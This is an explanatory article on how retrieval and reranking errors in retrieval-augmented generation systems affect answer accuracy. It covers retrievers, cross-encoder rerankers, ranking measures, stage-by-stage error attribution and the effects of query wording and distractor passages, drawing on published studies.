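# How Retrieval and Reranking Errors Affect the Answers of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems

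## How a search system and a language model produce an answer together

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages that a language model can use to answer a question. The search system looks through a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a company's internal files, and ranks what it finds. The top passages go into the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. Without these passages, the model has only what it learned in training, which may be out of date or not cover the subject. With RAG, an operator can update the answers by editing the collection, without retraining the model.

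*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the design. Its system connected BART, a text generator, to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and set new records on several question-answering tests. The system had no reranker, which many later systems add.

A system with a reranker has three main parts. The retriever quickly searches the whole collection and picks a few dozen or a few hundred candidate passages. The reranker, a slower and more accurate model, rescores those candidates and selects which ones to pass on. The generator, a language model, reads the selected passages and writes the answer. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) includes a question that we will use as an example: "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?"

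### Finding candidate passages

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the documents into passages, also called chunks. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. Short passages let a search return the relevant fragment rather than a long article, but Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* that each one must still hold enough context to be useful. Splitting can introduce errors, because if a boundary runs through the middle of a table or a long definition, no single passage contains all of it.

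The older way to search is keyword matching. BM25, a scoring formula with roots in the 1970s and 1980s, adds up points for the words a passage shares with the question, regardless of their order. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages lose points for their length.

An embedding retriever compares texts through vectors, which are lists of numbers. One neural network, the question encoder E_Q, turns the question into a vector, and a passage encoder E_P does the same for each passage. The score is the dot product of the two vectors:

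sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training adjusts the encoders so that a question scores higher with a passage that answers it than with passages that do not. Because the passage vectors do not depend on the question, the system can compute them in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues took about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to compute the vectors for the 21 million Wikipedia passages, and another 8.5 hours to build the index. A single server could then handle 995 questions a second.

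For the example question, BM25's top result was a passage about British Cycling, the sport's governing body, that mentions England and Ireland several times but is unrelated to the question. The embedding retriever returned a passage from the article on the Irish Sea, presumably because its vectors place "body of water" close to "sea" and "channel". BM25 did better on a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*. It matched the rare name and found the actor, Paul Kaye, while the embedding retriever returned a passage about a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl.

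On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the embedding retriever had a passage with the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. Better retrieval also led to better answers. With the same kind of answering model, 41.5% of answers were exactly correct with embeddings and 32.6% with BM25. But on SQuAD, whose annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage and so tended to reuse its words, BM25 retrieved the answer more often, for 68.8% of questions compared with 63.2%. Many systems now combine the two methods, but this doesn't always improve retrieval. Adding their scores together gave 71.5% on SQuAD, higher than either method alone, but 76.6% on Natural Questions, lower than embeddings alone.

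### Why the reranker is more accurate, and slower

An embedding retriever computes one vector for each passage before it receives a question. The vector for the Irish Sea passage has to represent passenger traffic, trade and the straits that lead to the Atlantic in the same 768 numbers, whichever part a user later asks about. The usual kind of reranker, a cross-encoder, takes the question and the passage as a single input, so the network can compare every word of one with every word of the other. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives this difference as the reason the cross-encoder outperformed the other strategies it tested.

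*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) also derives a mathematical limit on single-vector retrieval. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible group of k documents, some question must rank exactly that group on top, with a score gap of at least 2γ to the rest. Each group then needs its own question vector, and these vectors must stay a minimum distance apart. Only a limited number fit into d dimensions, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d groups. With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, the vectors need at least 425 dimensions for groups of 100 and at least 3,296 for groups of 1,000. Most embeddings in web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

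Real embedding models fall well short of what the bound allows. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short documents listing things that people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. The best embedding models placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in their top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, answered every question correctly when given all 46 documents and all the questions in one prompt. BM25 did nearly as well, but its score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms. They designed the test to expose the weakness of embedding models, so its failure rates do not carry over to ordinary questions, but it does isolate the accuracy lost by compressing a document before the question is known.

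Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, showed that joint reading improves rankings for ordinary search queries. They took the top 1,000 BM25 results for each query and had the language model BERT read each passage together with the query to estimate the probability that it was relevant. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the first relevant passage is at rank 1, 1/2 at rank 2, 1/3 at rank 3 and so on, and 0 if no relevant passage is in the top 10. Reranking raised the average from 16.7 to 36.5 on a scale of 100.

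A cross-encoder has no passage vectors to compute in advance and store, so it must run again for every pair of question and passage. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) estimated in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the closest match to one new question among the 40 million on Quora would take over 50 hours this way, against a few milliseconds with stored vectors and a good index. The retriever therefore searches the whole collection, and the reranker scores only the candidates it returns, so reranking time grows only with the number of candidates. Reranking is still much slower than retrieval. In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) tested a system for finding texts by hidden properties, such as an author's style or an implied political stance, and measured 48 milliseconds for the embedding search. A reranker that made one call to a language model added 0.95 seconds, and one that made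 65 calls added 8.2 seconds.

A reranker that is more accurate on average can still make some rankings worse. On one of the tasks tested, finding tweets that take a certain stance on a conflict, the reranker improved the ranking for 93 of 281 queries and made it worse for 76.

### What a reranker cannot recover

If the retriever misses the Irish Sea passage, the reranker cannot promote it. *LUCid* (2026) explains that the passages a reranker keeps are a subset of the candidates, so they cannot include more relevant passages than the candidates did. The retriever's recall, the share of all relevant passages that it found, is therefore an upper limit for every later stage. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) gives an extreme example from product recommendation. On a dataset of Amazon film purchases, the top 100 candidates had a recall of 2.95%, so even a perfect reranker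 would show the right item to fewer than three users in a hundred.

A longer candidate list can include more of the relevant documents. In a task of finding maths problems with similar solutions, Abdalla and colleagues found 41% of the relevant documents in the retriever's top 100 and 87% in its top 1,000. But giving the reranker a larger pool did not improve its rankings. Some newer designs are not limited to the initial list because they go back to the collection for more documents. *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026), which calls this limit "bounded recall", examines a method that follows links in a graph of the collection to fetch more documents during reranking.

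### The cut-off and three measures of a ranking

After reranking, the system keeps the k highest-ranked passages and discards the rest. The number k is the cut-off, or "top k", and Oche and colleagues give three to five as typical. Suppose k is 3 and the reranker returns the following list for the example question. The Irish Sea and British Cycling passages are the real ones from above, and the other three are invented.

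| Rank | Passage | Content | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irish Sea | The sea and the traffic across it between Great Britain and Ireland | Yes |
| 2 | North Channel | The strait between Scotland and Northern Ireland | No |
| 3 | British Cycling | How cycling is organised in England and Ireland | No |
| 4 | Isle of Man | An island in the Irish Sea, between Great Britain and Ireland | Yes |
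| 5 | English Channel | The water between England and France | No |

A relevant passage contains the information needed to answer the question. Suppose the collection holds only two relevant passages, and the system selects three passages, one of which is relevant. Recall at the cut-off is the share of the relevant passages that the system selected, here 1/2. Precision is the share of the selected passages that are relevant, here 1/3.

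Neither figure depends on the order of passages within the selection, but normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does. In its simplest form, a relevant passage at rank i scores 1/log₂(i + 1), so relevant passages at ranks 1 to 5 score 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.39, rounded to two decimal places. The list above scores 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best possible order, with both relevant passages on top, would score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. Dividing the first total by the second gives an nDCG of 0.88 over the five passages, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

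The low recall does no harm here because the Irish Sea passage is enough to answer the question. If the question were "What do companies X and Y pay their designers?" and each salary were in a different passage, a recall of 1/2 would leave out half of the answer.

### What the generator receives

The system now assembles the prompt, which is the generator's input. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well generators use retrieved text, describes the prompt as usually containing an instruction, the user's question and the selected passages. These passages are called the context. The prompt normally omits the ranker's scores, so a passage that the reranker scored 0.98 and one narrowly selected at 0.31 both appear as plain text, and only their order may indicate which scored higher.

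In the original design, Lewis and colleagues had the generator compute the probability of an answer from each passage separately, then weighted each result by the retriever's probability for that passage and added them up. Passages with a lower retriever probability therefore had less influence on the answer. With the usual prompt today, the generator has to determine how much weight to give each passage.

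The language model can also draw on parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training rather than from the context. The term refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. A modern language model can name the Irish Sea without any passages. In the experiments of Lewis and colleagues, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, although clues in the passages may have helped with some of them. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the search worked. To keep parametric knowledge out of their test, Itai and colleagues wrote questions about fictional companies, products and people.

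When the context does not support an answer, the generator can abstain, or decline to give one. Itai and colleagues list three situations that call for abstention: the evidence is missing, the passages contradict each other, or splitting has cut a passage short. They prompt the model to answer from the context and to say so when it cannot. If both relevant passages are missing from the example, a model that follows such an instruction abstains, while one that ignores it correctly answers "the Irish Sea" from parametric knowledge. A test that counts only correct answers would give the second model a higher score.

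### Three results of a ranking error

A ranking error can push a needed passage below the cut-off, let an unhelpful passage into the context, or change the order of the same passages. Small changes to the list of five can have any of these effects.

| Change to the list | Passages in the prompt, in order | Recall at 3 | Precision at 3 | nDCG at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Irish Sea, North Channel, British Cycling | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.88 |
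| Irish Sea and English Channel swap places | English Channel, North Channel, British Cycling | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| British Cycling and English Channel swap places | Irish Sea, North Channel, English Channel | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.88 |
| Irish Sea moves down to rank 3 | North Channel, British Cycling, Irish Sea | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.57 |

In the first swap, the generator loses the passage it needs. It can abstain, fall back on parametric knowledge, or answer from the remaining passages, and the English Channel is a likely wrong answer. With a fixed cut-off, another passage always replaces the one that drops out, so a real error of this kind often does damage through both the missing passage and its replacement.

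The second swap leaves the Irish Sea passage in place and replaces one irrelevant passage with another. All three measures stay the same because they treat every irrelevant passage alike. But the English Channel passage is more likely to mislead the generator than the British Cycling passage, because the English Channel is also a body of water. The English Channel passage is a distractor, a passage related to the question that does not contain the answer. The standard measures leave out a passage's distracting effect, which is how likely it is to lead a model to a wrong answer.

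The last change only reorders the three passages the generator receives, yet nDCG falls to 0.57, close to the 0.50 of the list without the answer. nDCG discounts lower ranks on the assumption that readers start at the top and may stop early, as people do with search results. A language model processes the whole prompt, which is one reason researchers have built separate measures for language-model readers. Whether reordering changes the answer depends on how the particular model uses text at different positions in its prompt.

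## Finding the stage that caused a wrong answer

A wrong answer alone is not enough to identify which part of the system failed. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical company chatbot that tells an employee the documents contain nothing about parental leave for new staff. The logs show that the generator received the passage with the number of days but did not use it, although an engineer who saw only the answer would suspect the retriever. The same chatbot correctly explains what GDPR stands for, even though the retriever missed the section that defines it, because the generator had learned the answer in training. This retrieval fault stays hidden until someone asks about the company's own procedures, which the generator could not have learned in training.

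### Splitting accuracy into factors

A system can reach a correct answer in two ways. Either the evidence gets through to the generator, which uses it, or the evidence is missing and the generator answers correctly anyway. Answer accuracy is the sum of the two:

accuracy = P(evidence retrieved) × P(it survives the cut-off) × P(correct given that context) + P(evidence missing) × P(correct anyway)

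The retrieval rate, P(evidence retrieved), is the share of questions for which the retriever includes the evidence among its candidates. If a question needs two passages, both must be included. The survival rate, P(it survives the cut-off), is the share of those questions for which the reranker keeps the evidence in the top k. The use rate, P(correct given that context), is the share of questions that the generator answers correctly when it has the evidence. This rate depends on the generator, the other passages in the prompt and their order. The fallback rate, P(correct anyway), is the share of questions that the generator answers correctly without the evidence, through parametric knowledge, clues in other passages or luck. P(evidence missing) is 1 minus the product of the retrieval and survival rates.

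Suppose a system has a retrieval rate of 0.9, a survival rate of 0.9, a use rate of 0.85 and a fallback rate of 0.2. The evidence reaches the generator for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the questions, and the generator uses it to answer 0.81 × 0.85 = 0.689 of all questions correctly. For the remaining 0.19 of the questions, the evidence never reaches the generator, but correct answers without it add 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.038, so the system's accuracy is 0.727.

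| Invented system | Retrieval | Survival | Use | Fallback | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reranker | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.727 |
| Perfect reranker | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.785 |
| Perfect reranker that also selects more misleading passages | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.731 |

A perfect reranker, one that never drops evidence the retriever found, would get the evidence to the generator for nine more questions in every hundred but raise accuracy by less than six points. The generator would have answered some of the nine correctly without the evidence, and would still answer some incorrectly with it. Each of the nine therefore adds an average of 0.65 correct answers here, which is the use rate minus the fallback rate. If the generator could answer 70% of the questions correctly from training alone, the same reranker would raise accuracy by just over one point.

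In the last row, the other passages that the perfect reranker selects along with the evidence lower the use rate to 0.79, which removes almost all of the gain. At a use rate of 0.785, there would be no gain.

The formula is exact if each rate comes from the questions that reached that stage. But improving one rate can change the others. A reranker that keeps more of the evidence also chooses different passages to go with it, and better rankers can select more distracting ones, as a later section explains. A higher cut-off also keeps more evidence, but it gives the generator more text to sort through. If the evidence for a question ranks low, the question is probably vague or about an obscure subject, so the generator may struggle with it even after a better reranker has kept the passage.

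### Sixteen error types, two from reranking

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sort errors into 16 types across four stages: splitting the documents into chunks (E1 to E3), retrieval (E4 to E6), reranking (E7 and E8) and generation (E9 to E16). Their examples come from a system they built to resemble current industrial ones, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, as the generator. For most of the tests, they used DragonBall, a set of questions on finance, law and medicine.

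In E7, "low recall", the retriever finds a chunk needed to answer the question, but the reranker places it below the cut-off. One question asked whether H. Price or G. Torres had received the longer prison sentence. The system answered Torres, with four years, and added that the context did not include Price's sentence. Price had received eight years, and the retriever had found the chunk containing this information.

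In E8, "low precision", irrelevant chunks rank high and mislead the generator. In one example, the system was asked which stock exchange the company Retail Emporium trades on, and it answered the New York Stock Exchange. It should have abstained, but the reranker had put chunks that mention New York near the top.

E7 lowers the survival rate. E8 lowers the use rate if the evidence is also in the prompt. If the evidence is missing, E8 can lead the system to give a wrong answer when it should abstain. The taxonomy has no separate error type for passages placed in a harmful order.

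Leung and colleagues then used an automatic labeller to assign each wrong answer to one stage. They ran it on the English and Chinese versions of DragonBall and on CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

| | DragonBall, English | CLAPnq | DragonBall, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 832 | 1,222 | 1,284 |
| Chunking | 28.7% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Retrieval | 31.5% | 21.7% | 25.0% |
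| Reranking | 7.1% | 2.0% | 31.1% |
| Generation | 32.7% | 76.4% | 28.8% |

(The paper prints 29.7% for chunking in English, but its own counts, 239 out of 832, give 28.7%.)

The reranker had few chances to drop the evidence, because it kept five of eight chunks on DragonBall and three of five on CLAPnq. A reranker that cuts a hundred candidates down to five has many more chances. Even so, the same eight-to-five setting produced a reranking share of 31.1% in Chinese. Leung and colleagues do not explain the increase, but they used the same reranker in both languages, and it may handle Chinese less well.

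### How far to trust the labels

The labeller works backwards from the answer. It first uses a language model to identify the chunks that contain the necessary information, and treats these as the gold chunks. It records a generation error if more than half of them reached the generator, or if it found none, since the collection may then not contain an answer. Otherwise, it records a reranking error if the reranker removed a gold chunk that the retriever had found. It attributes the remaining errors to chunking or retrieval, depending on how many of the question's main concepts appear in the gold chunks.

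This procedure can hardly detect E8. If the evidence reached the generator together with a misleading chunk, the labeller records a generation error. The paper's own example of E8, the Retail Emporium question, would probably also count as a generation error because the collection doesn't contain an answer to it. The labeller found 454 cases of E7 and only 28 of E8 across the three datasets, but these counts are very weak evidence of how often misleading passages cause wrong answers.

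To check the labeller, Leung and colleagues went through 377 wrong answers by hand and chose the earliest stage that had gone wrong in each. The labeller picked the same stage for 57.8% of them and the same error type for 40.3%. The humans attributed 46 errors to reranking and the labeller 45, but only 22 answers were in both groups. The labeller also chose generation more often than the humans did (122 answers against 93). Two other designs matched the human choice of stage less often: asking a language model for the error type in a single step (41.1%) and going through the stages from first to last (47.5%).

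Researchers can avoid arguments about which stage caused a wrong answer by planting the fault themselves. Naveed and colleagues altered the input or output of one stage while the system was running and let the later stages run on the altered data. Their diagnostic tool, RAGLog, reads the system's logs and flags faulty stages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84 on planted faults and 0.73 on natural ones. Given the same logs, two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, scored 0.80 and 0.82 on planted faults but only 0.58 and 0.52 on natural ones, where they missed more than half of the faulty stages. Natural faults seem harder to locate, though some of the gap may come from natural cases whose correct label is debatable.

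Diagnosis is harder still when a system searches in several steps, because an error in an early step may only show up later. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at a known step of three-step questions and reran the later steps. A method based on evidence coverage located 91% of the faults planted in step one and none of those in steps two and three. It blamed step one in 96% of all failures, so the 91% doesn't show that it can locate faults. For faults in the later steps, a language-model judge and a method based on repairing individual steps were right in only 25% to 48% of cases.

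### Why failure counts disagree

Published counts of failures by stage can seem to contradict each other. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) examined 200 wrong answers from a system that searches up to three times and checks after each search whether it has enough evidence. It attributed 32.5% of the errors to retrieval, 31% to generation, 24.5% to the evidence check, and 12% to the steps that write queries and filter passages. *TASR-RAG* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64.5% of the failures it inspected came after retrieval and reranking.

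Much of the difference comes from which failures the researchers examined. Sun and colleagues inspected only cases in which the evidence was among the retrieved documents, which leaves out every failure of initial retrieval. With its original reranker, the invented system from above gets about 274 of every 1,000 questions wrong: 80 after the retriever missed the evidence, 72 after the reranker dropped it, and 122 with the evidence in the prompt. Generation therefore accounts for 44% of its errors, or 63% if the 80 retrieval failures are left out.

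The share of errors attributed to each stage also depends on the mix of questions. Aghajani Asl and colleagues took equal numbers of errors from four datasets. Retrieval accounted for 47% of the errors on TriviaQA, while the evidence check accounted for 28% to 32% on the three datasets whose questions combine facts from several documents. The full system, with up to three searches, correctly answered 84.7% of the questions in TriviaQA and 47.2% of those in MuSiQue, one of the three multi-document datasets. If the errors had been sampled in proportion to how often they occurred, the sample would have contained more than three times as many from MuSiQue as from TriviaQA, and a smaller share of retrieval failures.

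Some failure categories exist only in systems with a particular step, such as an evidence check. TaSR-RAG, the system that Sun and colleagues built, turns documents into short factual statements, assigns a type to each entity in them, and ranks the documents by how well the statements and types match the question. Matching and reranking accounted for 35.5% of the failures inspected, and most of these came from wrong types or missing statements. Only 23% of them, or about 8% of all the failures inspected, had adequate types and statements but a wrong ranking. The other 64.5% were classed as "generation" errors, but they include cases in which the selected evidence was noisy or incomplete, so the ranking may have contributed to some of them.

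Retrieval can fail because the collection lacks the needed fact, which no retriever or reranker could supply. Aghajani Asl and colleagues found that this was the main cause of the retrieval failures they studied.

Naveed and colleagues instead labelled every stage of 1,500 runs on five systems, so one run could have several faults. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% had at least one fault before the generator. Those faults may not have caused all of these errors, because 37% of all runs had at least one faulty stage, and more than a third of those runs still ended in a correct answer.

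The number of errors attributed to each stage also depends on how much evidence counts as enough. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for comparing systems, sets the threshold at 70% of the evidence because its developers had seen systems answer correctly from partial evidence. Suppose three of a question's five gold passages reach the generator and the answer is wrong. Leung and colleagues would classify this as a generation error because more than half of the evidence arrived, but under a 70% threshold it is a case of missing evidence.

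A stage's share of the errors also changes when a developer fixes a different stage. After their first analysis, Leung and colleagues changed how they split the documents and passed more chunks to the generator. Wrong answers on the English DragonBall set fell from 832 to 534. Generation errors rose only slightly, from 272 to 288, but their share rose from 33% to 54%, mostly because there were fewer errors in total. A developer can judge whether a change helped more reliably from the number of errors per thousand questions than from each stage's share.

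### Measuring every stage of the same run

A researcher can measure how often the evidence reaches each stage in every run, instead of assigning each failure to one stage afterwards. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) did this in 56 runs with the same 500 SQuAD questions, varying the chunk size, the number of chunks retrieved and other settings. For each run, Muthyam recorded how often the system retrieved a chunk from the right source paragraph, how often the prompt contained the answer, and how often the generator's answer matched the reference exactly.

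The table gives averages over the runs without added noise. The last column is exact match divided by the share of prompts that contained the answer. This ratio is an upper limit on the use rate, because the generator may have answered some questions correctly without the evidence.

| Chunks retrieved (k) | Right source retrieved | Answer in the prompt | Exact match | Upper limit on the use rate |
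|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.455 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.481 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.408 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.367 | 0.46 |

When k increased from 3 to 5, the share of prompts containing the answer rose from 74.9% to 79.6%, but exact match fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. Choosing a setting by retrieval alone would have meant choosing the one with the worst answers. In the most extreme configuration, with chunks of 120 tokens (words or parts of words) and k = 5, the prompt contained the answer for 81.8% of questions, the highest share in the study, but exact match was 19.6%.

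The fall may have a technical cause, though. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small and old model, and the system cut off any input beyond 512 tokens. The average input at k = 5 was 470 tokens. The prompt put the question after the passages, so if the system cut long prompts at the end, the generator may have lost the question. Muthyam mentions truncation as a possible explanation, along with the extra text making the evidence harder to use. With chunks of 140 tokens, exact match was 0.260 at k = 4 and went back up to 0.454 at k = 5. This suggests truncation or some other technical fault, because accuracy should not recover like that if additional passages were steadily distracting the model. The fall is therefore poor evidence about current models, which accept far longer prompts.

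In another set of runs, Muthyam replaced each retrieved chunk with a random one from the collection, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. As the probability rose from 10% to 30%, the share of prompts containing the answer fell from 0.672 to 0.541 and exact match fell from 0.421 to 0.339. The ratio of exact match to that share stayed at 0.63, so the loss of evidence is enough to explain the loss of accuracy, and there is no sign that the random chunks made the remaining evidence harder to use. Final accuracy fell in both experiments, and only the intermediate measurements distinguish missing evidence from trouble using it.

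The study also found that some answers were lost before retrieval. The system discarded very short chunks, which removed or broke up the answers to 23 of the 500 questions with chunks of 80 tokens, and to three with chunks of 140 tokens. The study provides little evidence about reranking, because its reranker used almost the same similarity score as the retriever, and switching it on changed nothing at the best setting.

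### Errors that start with the wording of the question

A user can lower the retrieval rate before any ranking takes place by phrasing the question differently. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions in five ways: in a more formal tone, with redundant information, with some ambiguity, and with typing errors in 10% or 25% of the words. The table shows recall in the top five results, in per cent, for BGE, an embedding retriever, and for BM25, on Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

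| Wording | BGE, Natural Questions | BM25, Natural Questions | BGE, BioASQ | BM25, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 36 | 36 | 45 |
| More formal | 62 | 33 | 35 | 38 |
| Redundant information | 55 | 24 | 33 | 25 |
| Ambiguous | 52 | 24 | 30 | 33 |
| Typing errors, 10% | 50 | 26 | 30 | 36 |
| Typing errors, 25% | 34 | 17 | 28 | 30 |

A formal tone usually did little harm, but typing errors in a quarter of the words cut BGE's recall on Natural Questions almost in half. Redundant information hurt BM25 most on BioASQ, presumably because every added word can match the wrong documents. Part of the drop for ambiguous questions is expected, because changes such as replacing "rapper" with "artist" remove information that the retriever needs.

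Perçin and colleagues also tested the generators separately. A generator's accuracy without any passages estimates the fallback rate, and its accuracy with only correct passages approximates the use rate under ideal conditions. Typing errors greatly reduced accuracy without passages, but the models mostly recovered when given the correct ones, especially when only 10% of the words had errors. Much of the harm from typing errors therefore comes from worse retrieval. Ambiguity lowered accuracy in both settings.

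Which stage matters more also depends on the subject. With BGE and Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, changes in the final answers were more closely related to changes in retrieval (correlations of 0.27 to 0.40) than to changes in how the model answered from correct passages (0.03 to 0.15). For redundant information on BioASQ, the pattern reversed (0.05 for retrieval and 0.35 for answering from correct passages). None of these correlations is strong, so neither stage alone predicts which answers will change. The systems had no reranker, and adding one might recover evidence that the new wording had pushed just below fifth place, but it would have to rank passages using the same altered question.

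Some systems let the model decide whether to search at all, and the wording of a question can affect that decision too. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) asked people to rewrite questions without changing the meaning. In up to 55% of cases, at least one of two rewrites reversed the model's decision about whether to search. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, spelling errors lowered the accuracy of the model QwQ-32B from 63.4% to 50.6% when it searched with BM25. With an embedding retriever, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.8% with spelling errors and to 43.4% with the human rewrites. The human rewrites covered only 100 questions per dataset, so the small difference between those last two figures means little, but ordinary rephrasing clearly lowered accuracy.

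Jang and colleagues also measured how often a model skipped a search it needed, and with spelling errors in the question this share reached 9.4%. These cases leave no ranking to inspect, so a developer who looks only at the passages and the answer would see a generator relying on its parametric knowledge, and could easily miss that a misspelt question led to the error.

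## When the ranker drops a passage the answer needs

If the Irish Sea passage from the earlier example falls below the cut-off, the generator's three possible responses affect the user differently. If it abstains, the user gets no answer but at least knows to look elsewhere. An answer from parametric knowledge does no harm when the model knows the fact, as most models would here, but it may be out of date, and no passage in the prompt supports it. An answer from the remaining passages, such as "the English Channel", is usually wrong and looks just like a correct one. When the question is about a company's salary list or last week's news, only abstention is safe, because the model never saw the facts in training.

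### Questions that need several passages

An answer that combines three facts from three passages may be wrong or incomplete if the ranker drops any one of them. If the ranker keeps each passage with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it keeps all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

| Chance that each passage survives | Both of two survive | All of three survive | All of four survive |
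|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

A badly worded question can make the ranker drop all three passages at once, so real losses are not independent. If the ranker keeps each passage 90% of the time, the chance of keeping all three is 0.9 when the losses always fall on the same questions and 0.7 when they never do. Assuming independence gives 0.73, which is close to the worst case. However, the second and third passages are often harder to find than the first. If a question asks where the director of a certain film went to university, the passage about the director's education may not mention the film, so it has little in common with the question for the ranker to match.

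A common way of scoring retrieval counts a search as successful once it finds one relevant document, so the score doesn't show whether others are missing. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval systems, guarantees at least one relevant document in every list of 100 candidates, but the lists still omit about 14% of all relevant documents.

*When Rerankers Work Together* (Chen, Hou and Rui, 2026) measured how such losses affect answers, using 600 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Rerankers kept half of the sentences supplied with each question, and Gemma 3 12B, an open model from 2025, wrote the answers. These were scored by F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of the reference and penalises both missing and extra words. A cross-encoder alone kept 88% of the evidence, and the answers scored 0.558. When BM25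 first discarded 30% of the sentences, the final selection held only 77% of the evidence and F1 fell to 0.505. Adding a better first filter to another reranker, Provence, raised the evidence kept from 78% to 86% and F1 from 0.527 to 0.568. In both cases, F1 changed by about 0.005 for each percentage point of change in the evidence kept, although the filters also changed which irrelevant sentences came through.

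### Separating lost evidence from added noise

A real ranker changes recall and precision together, so we cannot tell from its results how much each one matters. In *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, Li and Ouyang (2024) separated the two effects by simulating the ranker. They took two datasets that supply a pool of sentences for each question, with the gold sentences marked, and drew sentences from the pool at random. One rate set the chance that each gold sentence entered the prompt, and another set the chance for each distractor. Each run applied one pair of rates to a whole test set, and Li and Ouyang did hundreds of runs for each combination of dataset and generator.

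The data included 500 HotpotQA questions with short answers that combine facts from Wikipedia, and 452 turns from 100 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia. The generators were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct. The table gives answer F1 for three special cases, in which the generator received no sentences, the full pool, or only the gold sentences.

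| Dataset | Generator | No sentences | Full pool | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.828 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.298 | 0.545 | 0.671 |
| HotpotQA | Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.151 | 0.627 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | GPT-4o-mini | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.276 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.216 | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Mistral 7B | 0.203 | 0.233 | 0.268 |

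In the full pool for HotpotQA, only 6.5% of the sentences are gold. GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.343 higher with the pool than with no sentences, and removing every distractor added only 0.048. Even a perfect filter would therefore help this model little, and an imperfect one can easily do harm. Suppose a filter removes all the distractors but also loses all the evidence for some questions, and the model scores the same on those questions as it would with no sentences. Losing the evidence for one question in eight would then cancel the filter's benefit. For Llama, the break-even point is about one question in three.

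Mistral has no break-even point because it did worse with the full pool than with no sentences. Even a filter that deleted everything would have raised its score from 0.151 to 0.260. Exact matches fell from 20.8% without sentences to 4.6% with the full pool. Some of this may be due to style, since both measures penalise a right answer buried in a long reply. But Mistral scored 0.627 with only the gold sentences, so it could use the evidence when the other sentences were removed.

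The other runs show the same difference. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the selection's recall was the best single predictor of the answer score, and precision mattered much less. For Mistral on HotpotQA, the selection's F1 was the best predictor, so precision mattered too. Since a reranker cannot recover passages the retriever missed, Li and Ouyang advise developers with strong generators to improve the retriever's recall first.

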